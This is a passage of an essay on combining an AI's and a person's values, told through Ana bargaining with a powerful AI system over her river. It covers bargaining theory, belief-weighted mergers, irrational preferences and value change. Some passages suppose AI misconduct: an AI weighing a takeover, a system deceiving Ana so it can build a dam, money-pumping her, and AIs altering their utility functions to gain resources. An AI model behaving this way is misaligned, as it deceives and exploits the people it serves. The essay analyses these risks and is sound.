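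Another option is to rescale the utilities so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein gives an example of how this can go wrong. Two players each get 0 if they ignore each other, and a compromise would give the first −1 and the second 3. Their utilities already vary equally, so rescaling doesn't change their relative sizes. The rule picks the compromise because −1 + 3 is more than 0, even though the first player would do better to refuse.

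Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, wanted the utility scales to reflect power. In his example, a galactic republic bargains with a slug that may own one leaf. He sets each party's utility to zero at what it would have without a deal, and to one at what it would have if it controlled all the other's decisions. Controlling the slug would bring the republic only a leaf, so he multiplies the republic's utility by a huge number to make that gain equal one. The slug would gain a galaxy by controlling the republic, so he divides its utility by a huge number. As a result, the republic's utility dominates when the two are added together.

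This would leave Ana with nothing if both utilities were linear. Suppose she starts with 0.06 of the resources and the system with 0.94. She could gain at most 0.94 from controlling the system, and the system could gain at most 0.06 from controlling her. After rescaling, a unit of resources going to the system counts almost 16 times as much as a unit going to her, so the merged agent would give the system her 0.06 as well. Dai raised this problem in the discussion under the post, with an example in which two parties start out almost equal and the one with slightly more gets everything.

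Armstrong accepted the point but argued that someone who has no idea whom they will meet still gains from the rule on average, because they will be the stronger party about as often as the weaker one. Ana knows she is the weaker party, so she has no reason to agree to the rule.

### Bargaining over the share

Treutlein instead suggests first choosing an outcome that both parties would accept, then looking for weights that produce it. The standard way to choose the outcome comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash. Nash starts with each party's fallback, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement, and sets conditions for a fair bargain. There should be no other outcome that both parties would prefer. Parties in identical positions should gain equally. The outcome should stay the same if options they wouldn't have chosen are removed, or if either party's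 utility is measured on a different scale. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to maximise the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

Suppose Ana and the system would fight over the region if they failed to agree. She would end up with 0.02 of its resources and the system with 0.90, and the fight would destroy the other 0.08. With linear utilities, they maximise

(h − 0.02) × (1 − h − 0.90) = (h − 0.02) × (0.10 − h)

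The product is zero at h = 0.02 and h = 0.10, and it peaks halfway, at h = 0.06. Ana gets 0.06 and the system gets 0.94, so each gains half of the 0.08 that they avoid destroying. If Ana multiplied her utilities by 20, the product would be 20 times larger everywhere, but it would still peak at h = 0.06.

This 6% is a share of the outcome, unlike the 6% weight that got her nothing. With linear utilities, Ana and the system can't secure their bargain by turning it into weights. Any unequal weights would give everything to one side. Equal weights would allow the 6% split, but they would make every other split just as good, so the successor would have no reason to choose the agreed one. Ana should therefore ask for the successor's instructions to specify the split itself.

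With logarithmic utilities, a weight would work. With the same fallbacks, Ana's Nash share falls to about 5.2%, and a weight of 0.052 would deliver it. She gets less than before because being left with 0.02 would hurt her more, so she is more eager to settle. Her need therefore slightly lowers the weight she can negotiate, although it protects her once the weights are fixed.

Ana's share depends heavily on the fallbacks. If the system became better at fighting and its fallback rose to 0.96, while Ana's stayed at 0.02, a deal would gain them only 0.02 in total and her share would drop to 0.03. If the system could take everything without losses, its fallback would be 1 and hers would be 0. Any share for Ana would then leave the system worse off than no deal, and Nash's theory covers only cases where both sides can gain. Ana would have to contribute something new. If her cooperation raised the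 total from 1 to 1.02, an equal split of that gain would give her 0.01.

Even those figures may be generous, because Nash assumes that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's tastes. Treutlein describes a version that drops the symmetry assumption, so one party can get more of the gain. If Ana got 5% of the 0.08 instead of half, she would end up with 0.024, barely more than she would get by fighting.

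Her position gets worse again if there are two AIs. Suppose that without any agreement, each AI would get 0.45 and Ana would get 0.02. An equal three-way split of the remaining 0.08 gives her about 0.047 and leaves the AIs with about 0.953 between them. But if the AIs could secure 0.96 by making a deal without her, they would reject the three-way split, and Ana could then get at most 0.04. Treutlein shows that Nash bargains among several parties can fail when some of them do better by making a separate deal.

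People could keep a larger share if the AI is averse to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI whose utility rises linearly with resources and which has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying, and it might not believe such a large offer. By the same reasoning, a linear AI with a 90% chance would demand more than 90%. If its utility were instead the square root of its share, and it got nothing if it failed, the gamble would be worth 0.9 to it, the same as a guaranteed 81% share. It would then accept anything above 81%, which leaves up to 19% for people.

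### Two mergers that rational agents would refuse

Two months after proposing mergers, Dai found cases where Harsanyi's formula would prevent a merger. In the first, from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and if they split the universe equally, both fail.

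Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a successor that gives their utilities equal weight. If the successor has an 80% chance of success with paperclips and a 79% chance with staples, it will make only paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, so it refuses to merge. Both AIs would agree to a coin toss that gave each goal about a 40% chance, but the successor would never want to toss the coin, because an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer a gamble between two options to the better of the two. If the chances were exactly equal, it would be willing to toss a coin, but just as willing to ignore the staple AI completely.

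The AIs could get around this by tossing the coin first and then building a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. The loser would have a strong reason to back out, so the AIs would need some way to enforce the result.

Dai's second case involves different beliefs instead of incompatible goals. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each try costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils (units of utility) and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. On its own, each AI would try its combination, because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. A try would be worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so it wouldn't try either one. Both AIs expect to do better apart, so they don't merge.

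The two AIs have to agree to the merger based on their current beliefs, and by those beliefs each would be 0.7 worse off. An outsider might still think the merged AI was being sensible, since at most one of the guesses can be right. Dai concluded that standard decision theory was designed for individuals and may not suit an agent that represents several parties.

### Losing weight by being wrong

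In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell worked out what a merged agent should do when the parties have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

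If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so they both prefer this plan.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, it gives her the whole cake whatever the colour. If her weight is below one third, it gives Bob the whole cake, and in between it cuts the cake in half. To follow the plan, the robot has to change the weights when it sees the cake. Critch and Russell proved that whenever a plan can't be improved for one party without hurting the other, the weights follow this rule:

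new ratio of weights = old ratio × (probability Alice gave to what happened ÷ probability Bob gave to it)

If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Alice gets the whole cake because her weight is now more than two thirds. When the parties agree on all the probabilities, the ratio never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

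In effect, Alice and Bob are betting. They both like the plan because each expects to win, but one of them will get no cake. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect them to get 15 each from the bet, which is less than the 20 each they would get by sharing.

Critch and Russell were thinking of people or countries that share an AI, not a person who merges goals with an AI that forecasts much better than she does, so applying their rule to Ana is an inference. Under that rule, she could lose almost all her weight. Suppose she starts with 6%, and each month the system gives a probability of 80% to what happens while she gives it 60%. Each month multiplies the ratio of her weight to the system's by 0.75. After ten months her weight is about 0.36%, and after twenty it is about 0.02%. The events don't have to concern the river, so Ana could lose her say over it by being bad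 at predicting copper prices. Critch and Russell point out that two people can bet on Michael Jackson's birth year although neither of them would base any other decision on it.

Ana could avoid this by adopting the system's forecasts. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but Ana has good reason to agree with a far better forecaster. If she and the system gave the same probabilities to everything, her weight would stay at 0.06. But she would then be relying on the system to predict the effects of its own projects. If it wanted a dam, it could tell her that the fish would survive, and she would believe it because she had adopted its forecasts.

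Ana could also insist on a fixed weight, no matter who turned out to be right. She would be turning down bets that look profitable by her own estimates, but she should expect to lose them against such a good forecaster.

### What could protect a small share?

Ana could ask for a guaranteed minimum instead of relying on a weight. The successor would pursue the system's goal as well as it could while keeping her share at 6% or more, even if both utilities were linear. She could also agree to bet only with what she had above the minimum, so that bad forecasts could never leave her with nothing.

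The minimum has to cover what Ana cares about. Six percent of the region's electricity won't help her if the fish are dead, so she might ask for a river at least as wild as it is today. But the successor can't make the river completely safe, and a ban on all risk might stop it from doing anything, so the contract would have to allow some risk, such as a 1% chance of serious damage per century. A successor that gave her wishes no weight beyond the minimum would take all the allowed risk whenever it gained anything by doing so.

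A lottery would suit goals that are worthless when half achieved, like Dai's 60% of the universe. Nash also allowed for bargains that let chance decide who gains. Ana could accept a 6% chance that the successor pursues only her goals, which is worth as much to her as a guaranteed 6% share if her utility is linear. This would be a terrible deal for her one river, which she would have a 94% chance of losing. If she cared equally about a hundred rivers, she could ask for a separate draw for each and expect to save about six, with only a 0.2% chance of saving none. Separate draws would also be easier to enforce, because the system would never have to give up everything at once.

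Ana's weight protects her best if satisfying her goals barely lowers the system's score. Suppose keeping the river wild takes her from 0 to 1 on her scale and lowers the system's score by 0.0001 on its own zero-to-one scale. At a weight of 0.06, the successor compares a gain of 0.06 with a loss of 0.94 × 0.0001, or about 0.0001, and leaves the river alone. Even a weight of 0.0002 would be enough. At 0.06, Ana gets her way whenever this lowers the system's score by less than about 6% of its scale. The same weight could therefore get her everything she wants if she only wants one wild river, even though it gets her nothing if she wants as many resources as possible.

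Ana would even gain under Armstrong's rule if her wants were modest. Suppose she again starts with 0.06 of the resources but has no use for more than 0.07. She can now gain at most 0.01, so the rule multiplies her utility by 100 and the system's by only about 17. She keeps what she had and gets the extra 0.01. The system would notice this too. One commenter on Armstrong's post warned that agents would change their utility functions to attract resources under such a rule, and an AI could do this much more easily than Ana.

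She would be safer still if the system had little use for what she wants. In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter without money. Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. They have produced nothing new, but both gain because they value the same things differently. Ana might similarly give up any claim to the asteroids in return for the river, if she had a claim the system needed to respect.

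An AI that only wanted to prove theorems could still come into conflict with her, because it could always use more electricity and a dam on her river could supply some. It would build the dam for any gain at all if its goal gave her wishes no weight, but if it gave them even a small weight, the electricity probably wouldn't be worth the loss of the river.

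## Can human values be rewritten in a form an AI can read?

So far, Ana's utility function has assigned a single number to each state of her river. Real people's values are messier, so a treatment that made them readable to an AI would have to reorganise them as well as expose them. Different ways of reorganising them can lead to different decisions about the river.

### Do people have utility functions?

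In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that people commonly answer in a way no utility function can explain.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

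Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Suppose such a person has a utility function u, with u = 0 for winning nothing. Her first choice means that

u($1 million) > 0.89 × u($1 million) + 0.10 × u($5 million)

which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million). Her second choice means exactly the opposite, so no numbers fit both.

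Her choices break a rule called independence. If two options have an 89% chance of the same result, that shared part shouldn't affect which one you prefer. Allais's two choices differ only in the shared part, which is a million dollars in the first and nothing in the second.

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) examined 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called the pattern fragile. It is most likely to appear when the sums are large and hypothetical, and some experimental designs reverse it. The utility function can't account for the reversed pattern either, because that pattern also violates independence. *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) reports that monkeys and humans, given gambles with matching payoffs, both violated independence over a wide range of probabilities.

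People who break rules like independence may be making mistakes they would be glad to correct. In 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported that people often wanted to follow such rules, and revised choices that broke them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) modified their experiment and found that worries about bias in it were well-founded. One worry was that the original made the rules look attractive without mentioning any reason to reject them, such as the regret of turning down a guaranteed million and getting nothing.

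Preference reversals are a more direct problem for an AI trying to read someone's values. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a big one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect, using real money, and failed. In one of their pairs, the safer bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier bet had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The two bets are worth almost exactly the same on average.

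Suppose the system asks Ana to choose between a modest plan for her river that will probably work and an ambitious one that probably won't. She might choose the modest plan but demand more compensation for giving up the ambitious one. The system could get either ranking by choosing which question to ask.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) suggests why human values might be like this. Evolution gave animals many separate mechanisms for rejecting bad options before they do any harm. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. A more advanced animal can see a thorn bush and imagine the pain of stepping into it. Humans also have feelings, beliefs and social norms. Each mechanism evaluates one aspect of the situation, and according to Heylighen the brain never adds up the results into a single number. When the results conflict, something like a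 discussion among the mechanisms settles the matter.

Many neuroscientists would dispute part of this, because activity in one region at the front of the brain tracks how much people value things as different as snacks and money. But a brain could compute a rough common value for the options it is considering without having a stable number for every possible outcome.

Heylighen also argues that nobody could write down a complete utility function. He imagines a shopper with 24 criteria. Even if a product could only pass or fail each one, the shopper would have to score nearly 17 million combinations, and real criteria come in degrees and affect one another. This shows that Ana couldn't write down her utility function, but she could still have one. The experiments on choice are better evidence that she doesn't.

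### The money pump

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ever since Allais* that economists responded to Allais with theories that drop independence but still assume that people can rank their options. People can rank their options if they can compare any two of them and their preferences never go in a circle.

Separate evaluators like Heylighen's can easily produce circular preferences. Suppose a dam has to be built at one of three sites, and Ana cares about fish, scenery and her neighbours' homes.

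| What Ana cares about | Best site | Middle | Worst site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Gorge | Lake | Marsh |
| Scenery | Lake | Marsh | Gorge |
| Homes | Marsh | Gorge | Lake |

If she prefers whichever site does better on two of the three counts, she prefers the gorge to the lake, the lake to the marsh, and the marsh to the gorge.

Ana could lose a lot of money this way. Suppose the dam is due to go in the gorge. She prefers the marsh, so she pays $1 to have it moved there. She prefers the lake to the marsh, so she pays another dollar to move it to the lake, and then a third to move it back to the gorge. The plan is back where it started and she is $3 poorer. After a thousand rounds she has lost $3,000.

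Philosophers call this a money pump, and it is the standard argument for making your preferences consistent. People who make Allais's choices may be vulnerable to a version of it. Suppose someone has an 11% chance of a million dollars and pays $1 to swap it for a 10% chance of $5 million. The organisers then hold the draw in two stages. She has an 11% chance of getting through the first stage, then a 10 in 11 chance of winning the $5 million. If she gets through, she may well pay another dollar to swap her gamble for a certain million. She has then paid $2 for the million she would have had without either swap.

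Ana would presumably notice after a round or two and stop. But in 2020 the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz described a series of offers that exploits someone with circular preferences even if she sees the whole series coming. Still, a money pump needs an operator, and most people never meet anyone who knows their preferences well enough to be one. Ana is dealing with a system that might, and that could make her offers all day. She could ask for a contract that limits how often it may reopen a decision, which would be much less drastic than changing her values.

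### When Ana can't compare two things

People may also lack a utility function because they can't compare some options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions neglect values that can't be compared, which philosophers call incommensurable, and questions whether people or AIs ought to maximise expected utility.

Suppose the system can either restore Ana's river or save the village where her mother grew up, and she has no preference between them. If she valued them equally, she would choose the river if $100 came with it, because she would rather have the river and $100 than the river alone. But she still can't rank the river and $100 against the village, so her lack of preference doesn't mean she values the river and the village equally.

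Ana could lose money here too. She might swap the river and $100 for the village, since she doesn't mind, and later swap the village for the river alone, leaving her $100 worse off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has described a simple rule that prevents this: never accept an option worse than one you turned down earlier. Ana has already given up the river and $100, so under this rule she refuses the river alone and keeps the village.

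The rule doesn't make Ana worse off by her own standards, since she didn't prefer the river to the village. It would also stop the money pump with the dam sites, but there she would have to refuse the move from the marsh to the lake, which she wants. The money-pump argument therefore gives her a reason to get rid of circular preferences, but not much reason to force herself to compare everything.

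The system could describe someone like this with several utility functions, and treat her as preferring one option to another only when all of them rank that option higher.

| Option | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| River and $100 | 11 | 6 |
| River alone | 10 | 5 |
| Village | 5 | 10 |

Both functions rank the river and $100 above the river alone, but they rank the village differently. Together they describe Ana accurately and readably, and she needs no treatment to provide them. But they are awkward to use in a value merger, because the successor needs one number for the village and one for the river to add her wishes to its own with a weight of 0.06. If it averaged the two functions, it would be making the comparison that Ana couldn't make. If it left things as they were whenever the functions gave different rankings, whoever set the starting point would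 have a lot of power over her.

### Three ways to repair a circle

If the system needs Ana to rank the three dam sites, her three judgements can't form a circle. The clinic only has to reverse one of them to break it.

| Judgement the clinic reverses | Her new ranking |
|---|---|
| Marsh over gorge | Gorge, lake, marsh |
| Gorge over lake | Lake, marsh, gorge |
| Lake over marsh | Marsh, gorge, lake |

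All three rankings are consistent, but each puts a different site first. If the system's goal were to build at the lake because construction is cheapest there, the clinic could reverse Ana's preference for the gorge over the lake. It could then truthfully tell her that it had made her consistent by changing one judgement.

The clinic needs another principle to choose between the repairs. It might reverse Ana's weakest preference. Suppose she would pay $30 to move the dam from the lake to the gorge, $20 to move it from the marsh to the lake, and $10 to move it from the gorge to the marsh. Reversing the $10 preference puts the gorge first. But preference reversals suggest that a different preference might be weakest if the clinic measured strength another way. Ana could instead decide that homes matter most, which would put the marsh first. Or she could ask what she would want after learning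 more and thinking longer, though such idealised preferences have their own problems.

### What behaviour can't show

The system might avoid these questions by watching what Ana does and inferring what she wants, which AI researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this can't work without extra assumptions.

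They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. Her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, is then

π = p(R)

The system can observe only π. For any policy and any reward function at all, there is some planner that connects them. Suppose Ana spends years suing the company that wants to dam her river. Any of these could explain it:

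- She wants the river to run wild and plans sensibly.
- She wants the dam, and her planning is so bad that she always does the opposite of what would get it.
- She doesn't want anything, and acts out of fixed habits.
- She wants to do exactly what she is doing at each moment, and nothing more.

More observation can't help, because all four explanations fit everything Ana does and would ever do.

Scientists often handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could state each explanation. The habits explanation is very simple by this measure, because it consists of Ana's behaviour plus a reward of zero. The sensible explanation has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would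 pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic model of how Ana plans would have to include facts like these. The explanation that Ana wants the dam is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses the sign of her reward and makes her plan for the opposite of what she wants.

An AI that settled on the wrong explanation might build the dam to please her. The paper proves that choosing the simplest explanation can't recover the sign, as long as the programming language is reasonable. It gives good arguments, but no proof, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones.

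People read one another's wishes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. Nobody who knew Ana would think she secretly wanted the dam. But in harder cases, people's assumptions differ. In 1974, Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's choices. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If Ana makes the usual choices, the system has to decide whether she values certainty or has made a mistake. If she values certainty, it should respect her choices, but if she has made a mistake, overruling one of them might help her.

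An AI might pick up many of these assumptions from human writing, and Heylighen thinks language models already absorb human values this way. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, proposed starting from emotions that humans share with other mammals, such as attachment, anger and playfulness, and letting the AI refine its picture by observing people. They hoped a clever AI would also notice when people want compatible things. If one friend asks for Indian food because she likes spice and the other for Italian because he likes noodles, both might be happy with Thai. Similarly, Ana might drop her lawsuit if the dam had a channel to let the fish through. But the system probably couldn't work out from a list of mammalian emotions whether her taste for certainty is a mistake.

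### Armstrong's programme

Armstrong's response was to choose the assumptions openly. In the programme described by Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an AI does most of the work of inferring what a person wants, while humans supply the definitions and the method for combining the results. The central assumption is that preferences are comparisons people make in their heads, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". This gets around the problem with behaviour because it relies on what happens inside the person. It works roughly as follows:

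1. The AI collects many small comparisons, for example by asking short hypothetical questions. They have to be short because a long conversation could create preferences that weren't there before.
2. It gives each comparison a weight according to how strongly the person feels.
3. It finds the utility function that fits the weighted comparisons best.
4. It adjusts the weights to reflect meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wishing to be less jealous.

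Suppose Ana says that the restored river beats the river as it is by 40 points, and that the river as it is beats the dammed river by 60. Together, these answers imply that the restored river beats the dammed one by 100, but when asked directly, she says 70. One way to find the consistent gaps that best fit her answers is to minimise the sum of the squared errors. This spreads the 30-point discrepancy equally over the three answers, so the gaps become 30, 50 and 80.

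The same method resolves her circular preferences among the dam sites. If those preferences have strengths of 30, 20 and 10, the best fit puts the gorge 10 points ahead of the lake and the marsh, which tie. This is a fourth way to repair the circle, different from the three that each reverse a single judgement.

*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure with an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has picked up strange preferences about where objects lie on the conveyor belt. It also has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which is strong enough to eliminate those preferences. Another meta-preference, that eggs and cubes should count equally, is too weak to make them equal and only reduces the difference in how much they count.

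This procedure gives an answer even when the preferences it starts from conflict, and anyone who dislikes the answer can see which assumption produced it. But Armstrong claims only to build an adequate utility function, not to discover a true one hidden inside the person, and somebody has to choose the method. The strength of preferences is also difficult to measure. One commenter on the toy model points out that people can't use a scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others. Ana might give a kilometre of river 8 out of 10 and the whole river 10, without meaning that the whole river is worth only a quarter more. Armstrong also expects trouble at the end of the process, because people tend to disagree when a machine tells them what they really prefer.

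### Could brain recordings settle it?

Pugnet hopes AI will learn values from brain recordings. This could help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their proof covers only behaviour. If Ana's brain showed distress every time she heard about dead fish, it would be hard to argue that she wanted the dam. The system would still need to assume that a certain pattern of activity is distress and that distress reveals what she values. The second assumption can fail, since someone who is afraid of flying may be very distressed on a flight she is glad to have taken.

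Recent experiments have had some success with a much simpler signal. When people notice an error, their brain's electrical activity changes in a characteristic way, called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), the signal dipped at about 200 milliseconds and peaked near 300. Participants pressed a button only in the error trials, so some of the difference between those trials and the others may have come from moving a finger.

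The signal is useful for training robots because people produce it without trying. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses it as a reward, so that a robot can learn from a person's reactions without interrupting the task. *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) describes a system that detects the unspoken reaction "that's not what I meant", which could let an AI correct a misunderstanding straight away. PCWPlus' *Agyhullámok segítségével tanítanák és tennék ügyesebbé a robotokat* reports that Encord and Zander Labs are recording the brain activity of people playing Jenga. The companies look for signs of reactions such as surprise and uncertainty, which they hope will help robots recognise mistakes. The project is at an early stage and doesn't aim to read thoughts.

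This is still far from reading values. From an error signal, the system could learn that Ana thinks something has gone wrong, but not how much she minds or why. The signal might be the same for a plan that kills the fish and a misspelt name on a map. It also depends on what she expected. If she had expected the dam to be approved, its approval might produce no error signal.

False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose the detector is right 80% of the time, and Ana objects to 50 of the 1,000 decisions she watches the system make. The detector would catch 40 of her objections but raise 190 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

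Brain scans can get closer to preferences. In 2007 Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned people while they decided whether to buy products. Predictions based on the scans were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's own ratings of how much they wanted the products predicted their purchases much better. Predicting whether someone will buy a box of chocolates is also far easier than finding out how she would trade one river against a village. For now, brain signals would be most useful to Ana for prompting questions. If the system detected that something had bothered her, it could ask her what it was.

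### Options nobody has a concept for

Even if all this worked, the system might still fail to identify what Ana wanted. The sorting robot in the toy model shows how. When purple cubes arrive, there are at least three reasonable ways to extend the robot's utility function to cover them. Then stranger objects appear, some alive, some floating and some glowing. The robot's preferences are all written down, but they don't determine what it should do with a glowing object.

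Conitzer thinks people would be in the robot's position when they tried to instruct a superintelligence. He can't give an example of an option that no human concept fits, since humans could think of any option he described, so he imagines humans who serve ants instead. In one of his stories, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences must work out what ants would want if they understood physics. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. The humans know a great deal about ants, but they have many rival theories of how to infer what ants would want about space travel from what they want now. Conitzer doubts that there is an answer to what the ants would want.

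Ana could try to avoid the problem by telling the system to leave certain things alone. In another of Conitzer's stories, humans treat the anthill as sacred and do whatever they like elsewhere, as long as it protects the ants. The ants are safe, but they can never live on another planet, because that would mean changing the anthill. The toy robot has a similar option, a button that stops strange objects from arriving, and a cautious robot might press it.

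Superintelligent AI may turn out to be less alien than this. Conitzer considers whether humans, with enough time and help, could learn to understand anything important that an AI understands, and so still contribute usefully to decisions. He isn't convinced, and suggests that quantum physics may already be close to the limit of what people can grasp.

He also assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are, so he doesn't consider whether an implant like Ana's could give people new concepts. If it could, she might later have an opinion about an option she can't imagine now. The system couldn't find that opinion by reading her present values, however clearly they were written, because it would depend on how the implant had changed her.

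## Which preferences would survive the change?

Besides an implant, Ana's offer includes a treatment that would change some of what she wants. She has to decide whether to accept it while she still has her present wants, and according to a well-known argument, an agent in her position will refuse.

### Gandhi's pill

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He doesn't want anyone to die, and he knows he would probably kill someone if he took the pill, so he refuses. Telling him that he would enjoy the killing doesn't help, because he is deciding with the goals he has now.

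The argument also works with Ana's utility function. If a treatment swapped her scores for the restored river and the dammed one, she would campaign for the dam, which would change the chances of each outcome.

| Outcome | Chance without treatment | Chance with treatment | Ana's present score | Her score after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored river | 20% | 5% | 100 | 0 |
| River as it is | 50% | 35% | 60 | 60 |
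| Dammed river | 30% | 60% | 0 | 100 |

Going without the treatment is worth 50 by Ana's present scores, and having it is worth 26. After the treatment she would rate her prospects at 81, but she makes the choice before she is treated.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives a proof that under certain conditions, an agent that maximises utility will never choose to modify its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent would make the change itself and that it chooses its actions using its current utility function. An agent might still change its goals to win others' trust, but only if it expected the change to serve its original goals better.

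### Wanting to want something else

People are less consistent about this than Gandhi. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug and hates the craving. If only the craving counted, he would turn down a cure, because it would stop him taking the drug. But he also wants to be free of the craving, a desire about his desires that Frankfurt called a second-order desire, so he would be glad to be cured.

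Frankfurt also imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. So you can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Ana might be curious what it is like to love cheap electricity more than fish, and still not want that love to determine what happens to the river.

*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (Douglas, 2011) describes a judge, James, who has a better reason to change. He grew up in a racist environment and knows that the feelings it left him with make him recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants. A drug could weaken those feelings. If James wants to be fair, he has good reason to take it and to hope that his bias doesn't survive the change.

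Someone who accepts the Gandhi argument can reply that James's wish to be fair is one of his present goals, so he is still judging the change by what he wants now. This reply defends the argument but makes it much less informative, because once wishes about what to want count, Ana's present goals could favour many different changes.

People also come to value things they couldn't have described beforehand. The philosopher Agnes Callard gives the example of someone who takes a music class to learn to love music she can't yet appreciate. She has only a vague idea of what she is aiming at, and she can't justify the effort by a love she doesn't yet have. But she changes slowly and can drop the class if she doesn't like the effect. Ana may not be able to stop halfway through her treatment, so she needs some way to judge it in advance.

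### Would Ana still put her brother first?

Suppose the implant would let Ana follow the lives of a million strangers as closely as she now follows her brother's, and the treatment would make her care about him and them equally. She now gives her brother's welfare about a thousand times as much weight as a stranger's. If she had enough medicine to save either him or two strangers, she would save him now but the strangers after the treatment. There are at least four ways to decide whether her loyalty ought to survive.

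She could ask whether she endorses the change now. She probably doesn't, since the treated Ana might let her brother die. She may wish she cared more about strangers, and the clinic could offer to raise her concern for them without lowering her concern for him. But the medicine goes to whoever matters more to her, so if she cared about each of a million strangers as much as she cares about her brother, he would still lose it. By this test, her loyalty survives. But the test protects whatever a person already approves of, including the bias of a judge who is proud of it.

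She could instead ask whether she would endorse the change afterwards, but her approval would be weak evidence that it was a good idea, because people whose values have changed usually judge the change by their new values. The treated Ana might see her old loyalty as a prejudice and be glad to have lost it, just as Gandhi would be glad once he had taken his pill. If most treated people wished they had refused, even by their new standards, that would be much stronger evidence against the change, and Ana would have good reason to refuse it.

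A third possibility is to change in small steps and require Ana's approval for each one. Suppose each of ten treatments halves the weight she gives her brother, from 1,000 to 500, then 250, and so on down to about 1. The first treatment affects her decisions only when between 500 and 1,000 strangers are at stake, which may never happen, so she agrees to it. The slightly altered Ana then considers the second treatment, which looks just as harmless to her. After the tenth, she would give the medicine to the two strangers, although she would have refused a single treatment with the same effect.

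The blogger Scott Alexander described the same problem in 2012 with a milder version of Gandhi's pill. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to become 1% less reluctant to murder. He could do a lot of good with the money, and a man who is 99% as peaceful as Gandhi won't hurt anyone, so he accepts. But he is then slightly less peaceful when he judges the next offer, and after enough offers he could end up a murderer. Alexander advises picking a limit in advance and finding a way to bind yourself to it. Ana might decide that her brother's weight must never fall below 100, and have someone else enforce this.

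Even without temptation, someone could approve every step and still end up with bad values. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a 2015 blog post, considers someone who keeps revising their morality until it is consistent and they no longer want to change it. Their approval at that point doesn't show that the morality is good, because they are judging it by its own standards. Mistakes can also make the process stop too early. Someone trying to balance respect for old cultures against individual freedom could make the task much easier by dropping one of the two, and a value that has been dropped is unlikely to come back. If each step carries a 2% risk that Ana accidentally loses her loyalty, and she never recovers it, the chance that it lasts through fifty steps is only about 36%.

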